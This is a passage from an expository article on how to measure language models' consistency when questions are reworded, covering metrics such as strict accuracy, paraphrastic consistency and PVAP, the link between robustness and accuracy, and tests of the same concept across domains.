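The drop rate averages 25% over the four items for which it is defined, although overall accuracy fell only from 60% to 55%, a relative drop of 8%. The average of *h* is −0.07, a slight net loss, but its average absolute value is 0.33, so individual items changed a lot. Reporting both averages helps readers distinguish a general decline from changes that cancel out.

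Ackerman and colleagues tested seven open models from 2024 or earlier on three datasets, using paraphrases and superficial edits such as typos. The signed average never exceeded 0.07 in magnitude, while the unsigned average ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 37% to 33%, with a signed average of −0.04 and an unsigned average of 0.15. By the conventional thresholds for *h*, that signed average is a "very small" effect and the unsigned one is "small".

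The arcsine gives a difference more weight near 0 or 1, where statistical tests detect it more easily. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 scores about 0.30 in size, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 about 0.14. If the tester asks the original wording only once, accuracy on it is always 0 or 1, so the extra weight always applies. When the model gets the original right, one error in 20 rephrasings scores 0.14, almost three times the 0.05 drop in accuracy. The unsigned average also depends on the number of rephrasings. If a model is right on the original and has a 95% chance of being right on each rephrasing, its expected score is 0.05 with one rephrasing, 0.06 with four and 0.14 with a very large number.

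### How the number of wordings changes the score

Strict accuracy is even more sensitive to the number of wordings. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, its chance of getting all five wordings right is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With 24 wordings, the chance falls to 0.95²⁴, or 29%. The expected share of sets with conflicting answers rises from 23% to 71%, although the model is the same.

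The probability that two wordings get different grades does not depend on how many wordings are tested. For this model it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. In the constructed table, this pairwise disagreement averages 32% for grades and 44% for answers. Paraphrastic consistency, the score used by Srikanth and colleagues, is the probability that two wordings get the same grade.

When each item has exactly two wordings, pairwise disagreement equals the share of conflicting sets. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models that grade other models' work, presents each of its 880 items in two wordings. Comparing its share of conflicting sets with that of a study that used ten wordings would make its models look more stable than they are.

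Real errors are not independent, because a model tends to fail the same items in many wordings. A model that fails the same 5% of items in every wording, and no others, has a strict accuracy of 95% for any number of wordings. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 falls between this case and fully independent errors. Its mean accuracy was 89.7%, with about nine wordings per question. If its errors were independent, its strict accuracy would be about 36%, but its actual strict accuracy was at least 70%.

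Studies should therefore report the number of wordings along with the score. If items have different numbers of wordings, a tester can score each item by the probability that five wordings drawn at random from its set are all answered correctly. An item with 23 right answers out of 24 would then score 19/24, or 79%, instead of zero. Without such an adjustment, a filter that removes half the rephrasings will tend to raise strict accuracy even if every rephrasing it removed was sound.

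### What rewording did to 13 models

Faghih and colleagues applied these scores to 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. The table gives percentages on TruthfulQA for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Original | Mean | Every wording | At least one wording | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 69.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 9.1 |
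| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 13.1 | 51.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 37.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 | 13.7 |

Across the four benchmarks, mean accuracy was usually within five percentage points of original accuracy, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. On GSM8K, mean accuracy fell for every model, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Faulty rephrasings could explain much of that fall, since human judges disagreed with the pipeline most often on this benchmark. Majority accuracy, which a few faulty rephrasings rarely change, fell by no more than 3.3 points on GSM8K.

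Qwen 3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, but its original and majority accuracy were both 16.9%. According to the published rates, 22 of its 385 graded questions went from right to not right, and another 22 went the other way. The remaining 45 mismatches, about half of the total, were between a wrong answer and no answer, so they didn't affect accuracy.

On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, this model's instability came almost entirely from switching between answering wrongly and declining to answer. Only 1.1% of its original answers were right, yet 47% of its variant sets contained conflicting labels. It was right in at least one wording on 2.4% of questions and in every wording on 0.3%, so only 2.1% of sets mixed right answers with wrong answers or non-answers. Another 45% mixed only wrong answers and non-answers. A user would want to know about this switching, but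 it mostly shows that the wording affects whether the model attempts an answer, not whether it can retrieve a fact. By contrast, about 24% of GPT-4.1's SimpleQA sets mixed right answers with wrong answers or non-answers.

The highest conflict rate in the study's main results, nearly 48%, is probably too low. A set of rephrasings conflicts if the model answers some wordings correctly but not others, so the conflict rate must be at least the share of sets with any correct answer minus the share with all correct answers (strict accuracy). For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, this minimum is 27.2%, but the main results give 21.0%, while the paper's detailed results imply 30.2%. The detailed results also imply 26.5% instead of 15% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, and a maximum of about 65% across the study. The paper gives two strict accuracies for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%, and only the lower one fits the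 detailed conflict rates.

Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more accurate and more consistent. Reasoning before answering also helped on average. It lowered Qwen 3 8B's mismatch rate on TruthfulQA from 15.7% to 8.0%, though the comparison is not exact because the graded results covered 262 questions with reasoning and 382 without. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the same model's mismatch rate from 16.3% to 20.2%.

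More capable models also aren't always much more stable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, measured partly by consistency across runs and robustness to altered inputs.

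### Whether one right answer shows knowledge

Faghih and colleagues use accuracy on at least one wording to measure *latent knowledge*, which the model has but does not always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to write its own answer. Someone guessing the capital of France, for example, would have thousands of cities to choose from.

A model rarely guesses evenly among all possible answers. It may have narrowed the answer to ten plausible dates, which would give it a 10% chance of being right. If its guesses vary independently with the wording, asking the question in six wordings gives it a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of at least one right answer. Such a model has some relevant information, but few people would say that it knows the date.

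On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 got at least one rephrasing right for 74.4% of the questions it had failed in their original wording, but its most common answer across wordings was right for only 36.7%. So for about half of the questions that seemed to show latent knowledge, its most common answer was still wrong. The rephrasings reveal nothing extra if randomly sampling the same number of answers to the original wording produces a right one just as often.

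The proposed remedy, self-paraphrasing, also gives reason for caution. The model writes several paraphrases of a question, then answers with all of them in its context. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more right answers this way, which Faghih and colleagues take as evidence that the method recovers some latent knowledge. The table shows results for three of the seven models, as percentages of all questions.

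| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | No answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |

GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose by three percentage points, and its share of wrong answers rose by almost 29. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. Most of the change came from guessing more often. GPT-4.1's share of right answers rose by 2.4 points, with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-4o gave fewer answers, both right and wrong.

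### Broken formats and changed judgements

A rewording can also change how the model presents its answer without changing its judgement. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) separated these effects in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news texts into four categories. The models had to return the category and supporting phrases copied from the text in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times.

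To compare judgements, they looked for the category even when the JSON was faulty. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Rewording | Readable JSON, original → reworded | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 95% → 15% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 95% → 28% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 99% → 31% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | 99% → 31% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 97% → 96% | 92% |

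In one failure, Qwen2.5 correctly chose "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list. A program that reads only valid JSON would mark this wrong. When Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the original instructions, Qwen2.5 produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98% of texts, so chance does not explain the drop to 31%.

The repeated runs also show how often the category changes without any rewording. Llama 3 chose the same category in all three runs of the original instructions for only 88% of texts, so 92% agreement between two wordings is no sign that the wording mattered. Olmo 3 chose the same category across wordings for only 20 to 35% of texts, and Maiti and Chowdhury conclude that rewording affected its judgement as well as its format. But its category was stable for only 34% of texts even with the same instructions, so rewording may explain little of the disagreement.

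The study also scored agreement on whether outputs met all the rules, such as the permitted length of the copied phrases. Mistral scored about 70% on this, but only 43% of its outputs met the rules. The score must therefore include pairs in which both outputs broke the rules, so a high score can mean that a model fails consistently.

Some instability remains after correcting for format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of ARC questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across 12 instruction templates when the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 0.005 when another language model graded the answers. But when people graded the answers to 300 questions from six benchmarks, the answers from all 12 templates got the same grade on only 73% of the questions.

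Testers also must decide how to handle answers they can't classify. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded 3.2 to 8.7% of responses, including refusals and replies such as "cannot determine". If a model answers "yes" to one wording and "cannot determine" to another, this rule removes the disagreement, whereas Faghih and colleagues would count it as a conflict. Publishing the score with and without such answers lets readers see how much the choice affects the measured instability.

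## Separating stability from accuracy and difficulty

Two wordings of the same MATH-500 problem got different grades 11% of the time for Llama 3 8B and only 3% of the time for GPT-4.1, which makes GPT-4.1 look almost four times as stable. But in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 also answered 90.5% of all wordings correctly, compared with 26.6% for Llama. A model that is nearly always right has few wrong answers that could disagree with its right ones, so part of its stability comes from its accuracy. Srikanth and colleagues developed a way to measure that part.

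### Splitting the variance in grades

Their method starts from *θ* (theta), the share of an item's wordings that a model answers correctly. If a tester draws two wordings of the item at random, the model gets both right with probability *θ*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *θ*)². Averaging the sum of the two over all items gives paraphrastic consistency (PC), the chance that the two grades match. If E stands for the average over items, then

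PC = E[*θ*² + (1 − *θ*)²] = 1 − 2E[*θ*(1 − *θ*)].

To see how accuracy limits PC, count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If *A* is the accuracy over all wordings of all items, the variance of these grades is *A*(1 − *A*). A standard result, the law of total variance, splits it into two parts:

*A*(1 − *A*) = E[*θ*(1 − *θ*)] + Var(*θ*).

The term E[*θ*(1 − *θ*)] is the variance within variant sets, where only the wording changes. Var(*θ*) is the variance between sets, which exists because the model finds some items harder than others. PVAP, the proportion of the total variance that is due to wording, is the variance within sets divided by the total:

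PVAP = E[*θ*(1 − *θ*)] / [*A*(1 − *A*)].

It follows that PC = 1 − 2 × PVAP × *A*(1 − *A*). Since PVAP cannot exceed 1, PC cannot fall below 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*), which equals *A*² + (1 − *A*)². This floor is also the chance that answers to two unrelated items get the same grade. It is 0.50 at 50% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and 0.905 at 95%. A PC of 0.91 is therefore a good result for a model with 60% accuracy but almost the worst possible for one with 95%.

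Rescaling PC so that the floor becomes 0 and perfect consistency stays at 1 removes this limit:

(PC − floor) / (1 − floor) = 2*A*(1 − *A*)(1 − PVAP) / [2*A*(1 − *A*)] = 1 − PVAP.

Fleiss's kappa, the measure of agreement between judges mentioned earlier, makes the same correction for agreement by chance.

On MATH-500, the highest disagreement possible given each model's accuracy is 39% for Llama 3 8B and 17% for GPT-4.1. Their actual disagreement is 11% and 3%, which gives a PVAP of about 0.28 and 0.17. GPT-4.1 is still more stable, but by a factor of less than two.

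### Three models with the same accuracy

The three invented models in this table all have 80% accuracy over ten items.

| Model | Share of wordings right (*θ*) | PC | PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 on eight items, 0 on two | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.8 on all ten items | 0.68 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1 on six items, 0.8 on two, 0.4 on one, 0 on one | 0.888 | 0.35 |

Rewording an item never changes the all-or-nothing model's grade, so all its variance lies between items. Every item is equally hard for the uniform model, so all its variance lies within items. For the mixed model, *θ*(1 − *θ*) is 0.16 on each of the two items at 0.8, 0.24 on the item at 0.4, and 0 on the rest. The average over the ten items is 0.056, so PC is 1 − 2 × 0.056, or 0.888, and PVAP is 0.056/0.16, or 0.35.

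PVAP is a share of variance, not a share of errors. The mixed model's errors add up to the equivalent of two items failed in every wording. Half of these errors come from one item that it always fails. The other half are spread over three items that it gets right in some wordings, so half of its errors depend on wording even though its PVAP is only 0.35.

A model can also have a PVAP of 0 without being competent. When Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5% or less of the available examples, it made the same prediction for every problem, so it was highly consistent but right about half the time. PVAP is informative only alongside accuracy, so Srikanth and colleagues plot PC against accuracy, with curves that mark equal levels of PVAP.

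### Estimating the split from real answers

These formulas assume that the tester knows *θ* exactly, but in practice the tester estimates it from a few wordings. Suppose a model answers four of five wordings correctly. Putting 0.8 into the formula gives a PC of 0.68. But the five wordings form ten distinct pairs, and the grades match only in the six pairs of right answers, so the true figure for this set is 0.60. The formula's result is higher because it also includes each answer paired with itself.

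Multiplying each item's *θ*(1 − *θ*) by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of wordings, corrects for this. If the mixed model's shares came from five wordings per item, the correction would lower its PC from 0.888 to 0.86 and raise its PVAP from 0.35 to 0.44. Srikanth and colleagues give the uncorrected formula. Their dataset has about eight paraphrases per problem, so the correction would lower a PC of 0.91 only to about 0.90. The effect is much larger with two or three wordings.

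A corrected PC can fall slightly below the floor. If the uniform model got exactly four of five wordings right on every item, its corrected PC would be 0.60. Independent errors would be spread less evenly, leaving some items with five right answers and others with three.

PVAP also counts chance differences between runs as effects of wording, but a tester who has repeated each wording can divide the variance into chance, wording and differences between items. In the later study by Faghih's group, Qwen3-8B's answers on TruthfulQA differed in correctness 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time between repeats of the same wording. If the model was right about half the time, as it was in the first study, the most disagreement possible is 50%. The variance within sets is then about 0.34 of the total, with 0.13 from chance and 0.21 from wording. The other 0.66 comes from differences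 between items.

Rescaling can also make an apparent difference in consistency disappear. Srikanth and colleagues split their reasoning problems by whether a model given only one sentence of the problem could still predict the answer, then compared RoBERTa's consistency on the two groups. The table gives their results for problems about everyday scenes and about social norms, with PVAP calculated from the other figures.

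| Problems | Predictable from one sentence? | Accuracy | PC | PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | Yes | 85.8% | 0.914 | 0.35 |
| Everyday scenes | No | 79.6% | 0.840 | 0.49 |
| Social norms | Yes | 85.8% | 0.909 | 0.37 |
| Social norms | No | 90.7% | 0.935 | 0.39 |

On social norms, RoBERTa had higher PC on the problems that were not predictable, but it was also more accurate on them, and PVAP was almost the same for both groups. On everyday scenes, the difference in consistency remained after correcting for accuracy.

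The amount of pre-training shows a similar pattern. Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens. PC rose with every increase, and PVAP also fell up to 100 million tokens. Beyond that, the models stayed close to a single PVAP curve, so PC rose by about as much as their higher accuracy alone would produce.

### Whether robustness simply follows accuracy

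Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered that task. They conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, and that very high accuracy can indicate a model is ready for reliable use.

One study tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest, IMDB, consists of judging whether a film review is favourable, and the hardest, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions. The study ran each question in 24 configurations, combining two versions of the prompt template, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures. The noise conditions were no noise, spaces replaced with another character, and a random string at each end of the prompt. A model counted as robust on a question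 only if it gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in the share of robust answers.

This only partly tested rephrasing, because the paraphrase replaced a dataset's template but not the wording of each question. Both temperatures were also above 0, so some of the disagreement was due to chance.

To show that the result is not trivial, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare it with a random baseline, in which a model is equally likely to succeed on every question in every configuration. Under this baseline, a model with 80% accuracy has a 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%, chance of giving 24 right answers in a row. All nine models were far more robust than their baselines. On IMDB, for example, their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%, compared with 33% to 54% for the baseline.

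But the baseline is the uniform model from the table above, and a model beats it whenever some questions are harder for the model than others. A model that is always right on 80% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the rest is 100% robust. Suppose another is always right on 70% of the questions, always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 10%, and has a 50% chance of being right each time on the remaining 20%. It also has 80% accuracy, and about 80% of its answers are robust. It beats the baseline by almost 80 percentage points, although its answers to a fifth of the questions are unstable. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that some questions are harder than others, which is true of any ordinary test.

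The figure of 92.4% also combines easy and hard datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and much of the correlation reflects models being more consistent on easy datasets. It is weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models on the same dataset is also the more robust. On IMDB, accuracy ranged only from 95% to 97%, yet the least robust model changed its answer on 19% of the reviews and the most robust on 6%.

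The clearest exception comes from two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, their accuracy differed by about one percentage point, but their robustness was 78% and 56%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they differed by six points in accuracy and 40 points in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report these cases and regard them as modest departures from a strong trend, but they are the relevant comparisons for someone choosing between the two models.

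In an existing benchmark of questions about tables, models with similar accuracy can also differ in robustness. On its WikiTableQuestions dataset, Qwen2 72B scored 0.86 for accuracy and 0.75 for robustness, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.85 and 0.61. On FinQA, which asks about financial reports, the least accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the most robust, scoring 0.04 for accuracy and 0.63 for robustness. Its robustness score was high because the benchmark measures how much a model's grade varies, and the grade of a model that nearly always fails has little room to vary.

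A very weak model can also be consistent by always choosing the same option number. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The six weakest models averaged 24%, about what guessing among four options would give, and their scores on each benchmark were almost identical. BLOOM-560M and the much larger BLOOM-7B1 matched to two decimal places on all six benchmarks. One would expect these results if the models always chose the same option number, which would make them perfectly consistent because the options kept their order across paraphrases. Accuracy can therefore predict consistency well among strong models but badly among weak ones, where lower accuracy may even go with higher consistency.

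### Comparing models that are equally accurate

The simplest way to control for accuracy is to compare models that are equally accurate on the same items. It is best to match them on mean accuracy over all wordings, because the original wording may favour one of them. In tests by Faghih and colleagues on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 and Qwen 3 1.7B both averaged about 77% across wordings, but scored 80.6% and 83.1% on the original wording.

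*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* includes a pair of models matched in this way. The models it tests rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5. A *score crossing* occurs when a model rates the same recording as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording of the instruction and as a success (4 or 5) under another. The study measures accuracy by *mean error*, the average distance between a model's mean rating across wordings and the human rating.

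Some rewordings switched between describing the robot's action and describing the intended result. On these, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same mean error of 0.970, so mean error alone gave no reason to prefer either model. But Gemini's ratings crossed on 60.7% of recordings and Claude's on 16.4%. In a further test, each model had to choose the best of 20 recordings. The true ratings of Gemini's choices averaged 3.22, barely above the 3.16 from random choice, while Claude's averaged 3.98. The best possible average was 4.56.

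The study concludes that robustness and accuracy are distinct, and its data support this when mean error is the measure of accuracy. Across the 14 general-purpose models, crossing rates and mean errors on these rewordings correlate at only about 0.07. Adding two models trained specifically to rate robots, which had the lowest crossing rates and errors, raises the correlation to about 0.48.

With another measure of accuracy, however, stability and accuracy appear closely related. When models had to decide which of two recordings showed more progress, the share they got right correlated with their crossing rate at −0.893 over 11 models, so the more stable models tended to do better. Leaving out the two specialised models hardly changes this. The two measures probably give different results because they count different things as errors. Mean error uses a model's average rating across wordings,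 so deviations in opposite directions cancel out. It also goes up if a model rates every robot one point too high, which doesn't affect comparisons between robots. Whether stability and accuracy look separate can therefore depend on how a study defines accuracy.

Models can also rank differently on accuracy and stability. In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on multiple-choice questions with the options in ten different orders. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B scored 70.3% with the options in their original order, and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 56.6%. Yet the general-purpose model answered 39.0% of the questions correctly in all ten orders, compared with 33.2% for the medical model.

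To show such reversals, Cavalin and colleagues plot the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a given proportion of the option orders. The curves for these two models cross as the required proportion rises. The method would also work for rephrasings, but these results concern only the order of the options, and a preference for, say, the first option could cause them without any sensitivity to wording.

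### Why a combined score does not separate the two

An earlier paper by the same group, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025), combines accuracy and stability into a single score called CoRA. The method alters the options of a question by shuffling them, removing some wrong ones or replacing one with "none of the above". It then calculates a consistency index, which is 1 minus the gap between accuracy on the original questions and the share of questions answered correctly in every version. CoRA is the original accuracy multiplied by this index.

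On the harder of the two ARC science question sets, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 0.72 and a consistency index of 0.35, which gives a CoRA of 0.25. On TruthfulQA, IBM's Granite 3.0 8B also had a CoRA of 0.25, from an accuracy of 0.34 and an index of 0.75. The CoRA scores alone don't show that Llama was usually right but very unstable, while Granite was usually wrong.

The consistency index is itself mixed with accuracy. The gap it measures cannot be larger than the original accuracy, so a model with an accuracy of 0.34 cannot have an index below 0.66. This matters for two medical models that Cavalin and colleagues tested on MedQA:

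| Model | Original accuracy | Right in every version | Consistency index | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 24% |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 29% |

Requiring a right answer in every version cut both models' original accuracy by about three quarters. BioMistral looks much more consistent on the index, but its gap was smaller mainly because its original accuracy was lower.

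The 2026 paper replaces CoRA with an index called CORE, which has a similar problem. CORE multiplies the area under a model's curve by a measure of how close the curve is to the flat line of a perfect model. The area equals the model's mean accuracy over all the orders, because a question that the model gets right in 60% of the orders adds to the curve only up to 0.6. The closeness to the flat line depends on nearly the same quantity, so on MedQA the index is close to the square of mean accuracy. For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, the index is 0.424 and the square is 0.434. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures are 0.318 and 0.323. CORE therefore ranks the medical model higher and does not show the reversal seen in the curves.

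A combined score can still help a buyer choose a product if the buyer has decided how much weight to give stability. To find out whether a model's grasp of a concept survives rewording, a tester should report accuracy and 1 − PVAP separately.

### Controlling for difficulty

PVAP removes the limit that overall accuracy places on PC, but it still depends on the mix of items in the test. Suppose the uniform model is given ten more items and fails all of them in every wording. Its answers to the first ten are unchanged, but its PVAP falls from 1 to 0.33 because its accuracy now differs greatly between items. A test with many very easy and very hard items will therefore give a lower PVAP than one with items of medium difficulty.

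The choice of items strongly affected the results of Srikanth and colleagues. They sampled problems evenly across levels of RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer, so their sample had a larger share of problems it was unsure about than the ordinary test set. On the predictable problems about everyday scenes in this sample, RoBERTa's accuracy was 56.6% and its PC was 0.747. Weighting the results to match the ordinary test set raised accuracy to 85.8% and PC to 0.914. PVAP, calculated from these figures, fell from 0.51 to 0.35, although the model and its answers were the same.

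A tester comparing two groups of items, such as sunk cost questions about business and about medicine, should therefore match them by difficulty, using a measure that doesn't come from the answers being scored. For right-or-wrong grades, *θ* determines both how hard an item is for a model and how consistently the model answers it, so matching on the model's own *θ* would make the groups equally consistent by definition.

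A tester can measure each item's difficulty by giving its original wording to a set of reference models and recording the share that solve it. The tester then compares items from the two groups that have similar shares. Srikanth and colleagues used a related method, AFLite, to choose their problems. It trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and counts how often they correctly answer the remaining problems. It labels problems easy if the classifiers usually get them right and hard otherwise.

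A benchmark's own difficulty labels are a poor substitute for measured difficulty. In the study by Navarro Carranza, Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same on ARC's easy and challenging sets, with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89. Mistral-7B scored lower on the challenging set (0.75, compared with 0.84 on the easy set), but its accuracy fell more on the easy set after rewording, so the easier questions were not more robust by net accuracy.

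*Item response models* handle difficulty without having to match items. They come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different tests. The simplest, the Rasch model, uses the log odds of a right answer, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is its probability. It sets them equal to the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. For rephrasings, a tester can add a term for each wording:

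log odds = ability − difficulty + effect of the wording.

The tester then estimates how much each model's wording effects vary. This spread measures the model's sensitivity to wording and does not shrink just because the items get easier.

For example, suppose wording can raise or lower a model's log odds of answering correctly by 1. On an item the model has a 50% chance of getting right, the probability then ranges from 27% to 73%. On an item with a 95% chance, it ranges only from 87% to 98%. The model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases, but rewording changes far fewer grades on the easier item.

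A model whose sensitivity to wording never improved would therefore still become more consistent as tasks became easier for it, which is the trend that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found. Their results fit their own explanation, that mastering a task makes a model robust, but also fit the view that sensitivity stays the same and has less effect on easy questions. The difference hardly matters to someone who uses a model only on tasks it has mastered, but it matters a lot to someone testing the model's grasp of a concept, because unchanged sensitivity would show up again when the same concept appeared in a harder problem.

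Fitting an item response model would help decide between these explanations, but it needs more data than most of these studies collected. Each wording needs several runs to separate its effect from chance, and several language models must answer the same items to show how hard those items are. Items that a language model always gets right or always gets wrong provide little information, because they show only that its log odds are very high or very low. The Rasch model also assumes that a single ability explains performance on all the items. A test that mixes questions about sunk cost with long sums or medical facts may break that assumption, since a language model can be good at one and bad at another.

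## Testing the same concept in another domain

Suppose a model answers the question about the $8 million product correctly but tells the patient to finish her treatment. Its rule for sunk cost may cover only budgets, or it may be worse at medicine than at business. Either could explain a drop in accuracy between the two subjects. To tell them apart, a tester has to control what changes between the two questions and compare the drop with the change in accuracy on other concepts.

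### From new numbers to a new subject

A tester can write versions of a question that differ more and more from the original. These constructed versions of the sunk cost question start with the smallest change.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | A brewery has spent $6 million on a new beer. Launching it will cost $4 million more, and sales will bring in $3 million in all. Should it go on? | Setting, arithmetic, concept |
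| Cover story | Villagers have put eight weeks of work into a footbridge. Finishing it will take three more weeks and save them two weeks of work in all. Should they finish it? | Arithmetic, concept |
| Subject, with the facts given | A patient has got through five months of a six-month treatment. Tests show that the last month cannot help her and that stopping carries no risk. Should she finish? | Concept |
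| Subject, with facts to recall | A patient has put up with two days of side effects from an antibiotic she is taking for a common cold. Should she take it for the other five days? | Concept |

All four answers are "no", so each step also needs versions in which going on is right.

A model can handle sunk costs correctly and still get the question about the cold wrong, because it may not have learned that antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. A tester can rule out this explanation by stating the fact in the question, or by asking about the fact separately and scoring the concept only when the model gets the fact right.

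Putting a problem into a new story can lower a model's accuracy. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned abstract competition problems into realistic stories in *From Abstract to Contextual* and tested 61 models. Three experts reviewed each story to make sure the mathematics was equivalent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and from 90.0% to 80.0% on the 2025 problems. Each year has 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and three problems. Across the 15 models the study classes as proprietary, accuracy fell by an average of 13 percentage points. Cao and colleagues found that most errors came from setting up the wrong mathematical problem.

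However, the stories sometimes changed a problem's difficulty. One original problem is about whole numbers up to 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In the story, three parts of an energy system have values up to 729, and the sum of their cubes must be divisible by 2,187. The numbers are the same, but the solver now has to notice that they are powers of 3. Because the rewrite removed this hint as well as adding a story, a model that fails it may have understood the story but needed the hint.

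### When two problems count as the same

Isomorphic problems need the same steps with different facts, but researchers disagree about how closely the steps must match. The psychologists Herbert Simon and John Hayes called two problems isomorphic if their *problem spaces*, the possible paths from the start to the goal, have the same structure. Singh (2016) reports in *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I* that their example pairs the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between pegs, with a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. People find the Tower of Hanoi harder, so two problems can have the same structure and still differ in difficulty.

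Singh uses a looser definition, under which two physics problems are isomorphic if they require the same principle. The pair could be two projectile problems with different launch speeds, a kicked football and a stone thrown from a cliff, or two problems that look nothing alike. Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, also prefer the looser definition, because people solve the same physics problem in different ways and a strict one-to-one match of steps is unrealistic. The looser definition also suits a test of concepts better, since the brewery and patient questions both test sunk cost even though only the brewery question needs a subtraction.

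Under the looser definition, whether two problems are the same depends on who is judging. A physicist sees a spinning skater who pulls in her arms and a collapsing star as the same problem, because both conserve angular momentum. Beginners tend to group problems by the objects in them, such as pulleys or inclined planes. Wu and Ismaili warn that "isomorphic" therefore describes an expert's view, and that students may not see the two problems as related.

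Singh tested students' grasp of one principle with two problems about friction. In one, a spinning wheel drops onto a floor, and friction pushes it forward until it rolls. In the other, friction slows a moving object until it rolls. In both, the final speed does not depend on how rough the floor is. Of the 67 students who were given only the wheel problem, 43% argued that friction must slow the wheel down. That everyday belief gets the direction of friction's effect wrong for the wheel but right for the other object, so problems that share a principle can lead to different mistakes.

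The same can happen with a language model. Experts should decide which problems share a concept, and the test then shows whether the model treats them alike. Two problems may share a concept even if the model solves only one of them, and a model that solves both may have used a different rule for each.

A new version of a question should also keep the wrong answers that reveal a misconception. In a multiple-choice sunk cost question, one option should be the answer reached by subtracting the money already spent, whatever the setting. Language models often fail to keep such options when rewriting a question. Wu and Ismaili had a system built on OpenAI's models rewrite 13 physics questions and judged the 247 results themselves. The physics stayed the same in 95% of them, but the logic of the wrong options did in only 59%. When the original had an abstract setting, such as "an object", only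 5% of the rewrites had a new scenario. They rated 89% as fully specified and solvable.

### Matched pairs from different sciences

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built cross-domain pairs to test whether reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, improve the reasoning itself or help the model recall facts.

Their definition is strict. If *K*(*q*) is the set of formulas, constants and other facts needed for problem *q*, then *q* and *q*′ form a pair when

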